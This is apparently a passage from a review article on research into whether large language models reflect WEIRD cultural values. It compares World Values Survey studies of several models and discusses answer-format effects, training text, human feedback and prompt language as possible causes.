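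Whatever their cause, such errors are a problem for anyone who wants to use models in place of participants. In a statement from UMass Amherst (2026), Zewail said that social scientists should not do this. People would not necessarily guess better, though. Atari told Dolan that people are not very good at judging other groups' moral values either.

### Everyday norms in newer models

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) provides direct evidence that newer models understate the differences between societies. The researchers used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated 150 scenarios. Each scenario placed one of 15 behaviors, such as talking, flirting or reading a newspaper, in one of ten situations. The researchers asked four models to estimate each society's average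 rating. They measured how much the models' estimates varied between societies and how well the models identified which societies were more accepting.

| Model | Estimated spread between societies, as a share of the surveyed spread | Average correlation with survey ratings across societies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | .27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | .24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | .23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | .33 |

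All four models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their real size. They were also poor at identifying which societies were more accepting. Underestimating the differences can't alone explain this, because a model that halved every difference would still rank the societies correctly. The models did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behavior such as talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest this may be because people write more explicitly about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar.

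The errors were smaller for more developed societies, which seems to fit the WEIRD pattern, but most of this gap, and in some cases all of it, disappeared once the researchers adjusted for two other differences. People in those societies tended to have less unusual norms and to distinguish more sharply between scenarios, and both made their ratings easier to estimate.

Prompting in local languages helped a little, though some of the variation it added was inaccurate. Algeria and Saudi Arabia were a useful test because people in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models reproduced the difference between the two countries, whether prompted in English or Arabic.

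Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models to rate the scenarios without naming a society. In three of the models, these default ratings were closest to the model's own estimates for the United States, and in the fourth the United States came second. The default ratings were farther from the average of a model's estimates for all 90 societies. This is better evidence than the "I am..." task that models treat something like an American as the default person. But the default ratings resembled the models' estimates for Americans more than they resembled the answers of Americans in the survey. When the researchers compared the default ratings with the survey, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th closest, depending on the model.

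## Does the pattern hold in other models, languages and methods, and what causes it?

Qi and colleagues came closest to repeating the survey part of the 2023 study. They used the same wave of the WVS and a model from the same family, GPT-3.5 Instruct, but only 47 questions, all on social values, attitudes and stereotypes, and 64 countries and territories. Instead of sampling answers, they read off the probability that the model gave to each option and measured how far this distribution lay from people's answers in each country. For a question with *K* options in order, the distance is

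$$D = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left|F_m(k)-F_h(k)\right|$$

where *F*(*k*) is the share of answers on option *k* or an earlier one, for the model (*m*) and for people (*h*). Suppose 40% of a country's people call religion very important, 30% rather important, 20% not very important and 10% not at all important, while the model always answers "very important". The three gaps are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the distance is one third. If everyone in the country had answered "not at all important", it would be 1.

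The WEIRD pattern held despite these changes. The model resembled a country's people more closely if the country was Western, and also the more educated, industrialized, rich or democratic it was. These traits overlap, so Qi and colleagues put all five into one regression, where only income and being Western still predicted a close match. They call income the strongest predictor. In that regression, a country one standard deviation higher in income was 0.47 standard deviations closer to the model. Western countries were about 0.64 standard deviations closer than non-Western ones, but this difference only just reached statistical significance (p = .047).

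This regression suggests that wealth matters even among countries that are equally Western. But it can't fully separate wealth from American culture, because a yes-or-no label for "Western" is a much cruder measure than cultural distance from the United States.

Qi and colleagues' default prompt told the model to answer as an average person in an unnamed country. They also tried naming the country, which brought the answers a little closer to those of its people. This weakened the effects of income and of being Western, but both remained significant.

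They then grouped the countries by how well the model matched them under country prompting. It matched two groups best, and about equally well. One contained the English-speaking countries and parts of Western Europe and Latin America, and the other the main East Asian societies and Russia. Psychologists often use East Asians as their non-WEIRD comparison group, and a study of GPT that did so would miss the populations the model matches worst.

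### Other models

Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, gave WVS questions to five models, including three not made by OpenAI: Llama-3, the Chinese model Qwen, and BLOOM, whose training text covers 46 languages. For each model, they ranked countries by how closely the model's answers matched those of people there, then compared this ranking with rankings of the countries on each part of WEIRD. They used Kendall's correlation, which is based on how many pairs of countries two rankings put in the same order. Leaving ties aside, a correlation of .42 means that the rankings agree on 71% of pairs.

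| Model | Western | Educated | Industrialized | Rich | Democratic | Answers flagged as violating human rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | .28 | .24 | .15 | .17 | .42 | 13.9% |
| GPT-4 | .25 | .25 | .17 | .16 | .40 | 11.9% |
| Llama-3 | .23 | .26 | .17 | .18 | .38 | 14.7% |
| Qwen | .14 | .20 | .11 | .17 | .30 | 14.0% |
| BLOOM | .11 | .16 | .13 | .15 | .30 | 15.6% |

All 25 correlations are positive, so every model leans toward WEIRD countries under this method too, though BLOOM leans less than GPT. But democracy is the best predictor for every model and income is one of the weaker ones, which is nearly the reverse of what Qi and colleagues found. Zhou and colleagues used many more questions and did not control for the overlap between the five traits. Their distance measure also ignores the order of the options, so an answer of "very important" counts as equally far from a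 country where everyone says "rather important" and one where everyone says "not at all important".

The last column of the table concerns whether a less WEIRD model would be better. On some questions, matching WEIRD countries means rejecting violence. GPT-3.5's answer was that a man is never justified in beating his wife, a view shared by 91% of New Zealanders but only 23% of people in Tajikistan. Zhou and colleagues used three models to classify whether each answer violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They concluded that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that violated it.

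That range holds only in comparison with GPT-4. Qwen's rate is almost the same as that of GPT-3.5, which the authors consider the most WEIRD of the five models, and Llama-3 does worse than Qwen despite being more WEIRD. The judging is also questionable. GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM were the judges, so they graded their own answers. Their verdicts agreed with the researchers' in 91% of a sample of 150, but if about 14% of answers are violations, a judge that approved everything would agree 86% of the time. Some of the flagged answers are factual claims rather than opinions. One was that opposition candidates in "this country" are fairly often prevented from running, which is true in some countries.

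A WEIRD answer can also be wrong for the person asking. GPT-3.5 has no neighborhood, but when asked how often the police or military interfere with people's private lives in its neighborhood, it answered "not at all". Most Singaporeans give the same answer, but only 23% of Kenyans do.

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) is a larger test of newer models. It gave the WVS and a questionnaire about moral values to ten Chinese and ten American models, compared their answers with those of thousands of people in the two countries, and concluded that American values persist in the Chinese models. This makes it unlikely that the 2023 result was a quirk of OpenAI's models, although comparing two countries can't show whether the models are closer still to a third.

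### Do a model's answers resemble anyone's?

In *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (2025), Boelaert, Ollion and colleagues offer a rival reading of all these results, arguing that models have no consistent social outlook. They found that models' answers on any one topic were strongly biased and varied little, but that the direction of the bias changed at random from one topic to the next. A model might answer like a young urban liberal on immigration and like a devout pensioner on the family. They call this "machine bias" and contrast it with both the view that models represent people well and the view that models side with particular social groups.

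If they are right, the term "WEIRD psychology" is misleading when applied to GPT, since a psychology implies some consistency across topics. GPT would also be a poor substitute for Americans, not just for Ethiopians or Pakistanis. The correlation of −.70 is less vulnerable to this criticism because it rests on 262 variables, and random errors tend to cancel out.

If GPT's answers correlate at .3 with the American pattern and the rest is machine bias, only 9% of the variation in its answers follows that pattern, and checking the questions one at a time would show little except error. The similarity scores would still fall with cultural distance, because a weaker match with the United States shrinks them all by the same factor. With 262 independent questions, pure error would typically correlate with a given country's answers by only about .06 in either direction (one divided by the square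 root of 262). Boelaert and colleagues could therefore be right about individual answers, and Atari and colleagues about a faint tendency across all of them.

Averaging does not fully rule out an accidental correlation, though, because countries differ along a few main lines, such as how religious they are. A model that happens to resemble one country will also resemble others like it. A model that answered at random would show no correlation with cultural distance on average, but a single run could show one well away from zero. Repetition is therefore better evidence against an accident than the size of the correlation. Atari and colleagues found similar patterns in six separate sets of questions, and all five models in Zhou and colleagues' test lean the same way, so any accident would have to be one that the models share.

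### Can the format of the questions move the result?

One kind of error that models share comes from how they fill in questionnaires. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions from the WVS and Pew surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or had the models reply with the full text of an option instead of its label, neither of which changes what the question means. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the models' overall average by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries.

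This is a problem for the defense from averaging, because Khan and colleagues had already averaged over the questions and the errors had not canceled. The effect on the −.70 correlation depends on how reversing the options changes the answers. If it raised every answer by 0.1, the 2023 similarity scores would stay the same, because adding the same amount to every answer does not change a correlation. If it raised some answers and lowered others, the scores would change, and the order of the countries might change too. Rerunning the 2023 analysis with the options reversed would show which of these happens.

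Khan and colleagues do support using many questions. They grouped countries by their scores on Hofstede's cultural dimensions. With only one or two dimensions, the groupings were little better than chance. As they added dimensions, agreement between groupings rose above 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical. By this standard, the full set of 262 variables is a sounder basis for a claim about GPT than any single topic.

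Khan and colleagues also retested an earlier study's reported finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. When they repeated the comparisons with a neutral option, the model picked it every time. Without that option, a ranking of countries reappeared. Many WVS questions also lack a neutral option, so some of GPT's apparent opinions may come from having to pick a side.

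People's answers depend on the design of a questionnaire too. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) tested how ten changes of wording and answer format affected nine models' answers to WVS questions. They describe some of the resulting biases as human-like.

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* raises the most radical version of the objection. It tested 43 models on the U.S. Census Bureau's American Community Survey and found that the order and labels of the options drove the answers. Models tended, for example, to choose whichever option was labeled "A". When the order was randomized, the answers were close to random, regardless of the model's size or training data. A model that answers at random will look most like the group whose answers are most evenly spread, so a match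 with WEIRD countries could in principle reflect how much people there disagree more than anything about the model. But the census survey mostly asks for facts such as age and income, which a model doesn't have. Park and colleagues also found that the GPT-3.5 model they studied gave the same reply to several moral questions nearly every time, in some cases even with the options reversed, which doesn't fit random answering.

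The answer format may also explain why studies disagree about country prompting, which means telling a model which country to speak for. Eriksson and colleagues asked models for each society's average rating and found that they understated the differences between societies by about half. Khan and colleagues had models choose one option from a short list, and the answers for different countries lay about six times as far apart as those of real people, or about twice as far with a prompt the researchers had optimized. Because they compared these single choices with national averages, a slight difference between two countries could become a jump of a whole option. In 2024, Tao and colleagues found GPT models closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries, and country prompting improved the match for some countries but failed or made it worse for others.

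### Is training text the cause?

If "WEIRD in, WEIRD out" is right, models should match the countries that supply most of their text. The makeup of GPT's training data is not public, so Qi and colleagues used three stand-ins for each country's share of the data: the number of internet users, the percentage of the population online, and an internet freedom rating from the American organization Freedom House. The number of users, the most direct of the three, had no relation to how well GPT matched a country. The percentage of the population online did not explain the WEIRD pattern either.

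Qi and colleagues estimated that internet freedom accounted for roughly a third of the effect of being Western and a quarter of the effect of income. They included it because censorship keeps people's real opinions out of the text that models learn from. But countries with a free internet also tend to have liberal politics, and GPT may match their values for some other reason. The explanation also fits poorly with East Asia and Russia, a group that GPT matched well although internet freedom there was no higher than in the groups it matched badly.

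Comparing models trained on different text is a more direct test. BLOOM, which was trained on text in 46 languages, was the least WEIRD of Zhou and colleagues' five models, as the hypothesis predicts. However, it differs from GPT in much besides its training text, and a weaker model that often answers haphazardly would also have lower correlations with everything. The models from Chinese developers still lean American, but this is weak evidence against the hypothesis because a company's location is a poor guide to its models' training text. Qwen's training data, for example, includes a great deal of English as well as Chinese.

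Human feedback is the other possible cause. *AI political opinions differ from most Americans* describes research that compared models with groups of Americans. The research found that models trained with human feedback answered more like liberal, educated and wealthy people, and less like the population as a whole, than other models did. These differences are within one country, but education and wealth are two of the five parts of WEIRD. Qi and colleagues note that their internet-freedom result could partly reflect feedback, if companies recruit the people who give it from countries with a free internet. They could not test this because companies disclose little about who those people are.

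In an early abstract of their paper, reproduced in *Les LLM ont-ils leur propre vision du monde ?* (2024), Boelaert and colleagues attribute machine bias to the nature of current models "rather than to their training data only". Their claim concerns the part of a model's answers that resembles nobody's, so it can be true even if training text explains the part that resembles Americans'.

### Does the language of the questions matter?

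Atari told MacAndrew in March 2026 that his team had repeated the analysis with newer models and with the questions in Spanish, and that the results were largely the same. He thinks this suggests that the pattern comes from the training data and human feedback rather than the language of the prompt. He named no models and gave no figures in the interview. Spanish is also a weak test, because Uruguay was already one of GPT's two nearest neighbors in 2023. A model that answered exactly like a Uruguayan when asked in Spanish would barely move on the map.

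In a preliminary draft, *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu put 260 WVS questions to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek v3. They asked each question 300 times per language, using the survey's own wording in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. When they mapped the answers, these clustered by language more than by model. An American and a Chinese model both answering in Chinese tended to be closer together than a single model's answers in English and Chinese.

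This result could be consistent with Atari's despite the apparent contradiction, because all four models gave nearly the same distribution of answers in English and Chinese for most questions. A minority of questions produced the large differences. Answers cluster by language if they differ more between languages than between models, and these models differed little. A model's answers could therefore shift enough to form a separate cluster while the same countries remained closest to it.

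Answering in Chinese also did not make the models resemble Chinese respondents. Han and Liu placed the models on a common ideological scale with about 6,800 people from the United States, Taiwan and mainland China. In all three versions of the survey, the people were clearly separated from all four models, much as people had been from GPT in the 2023 study.
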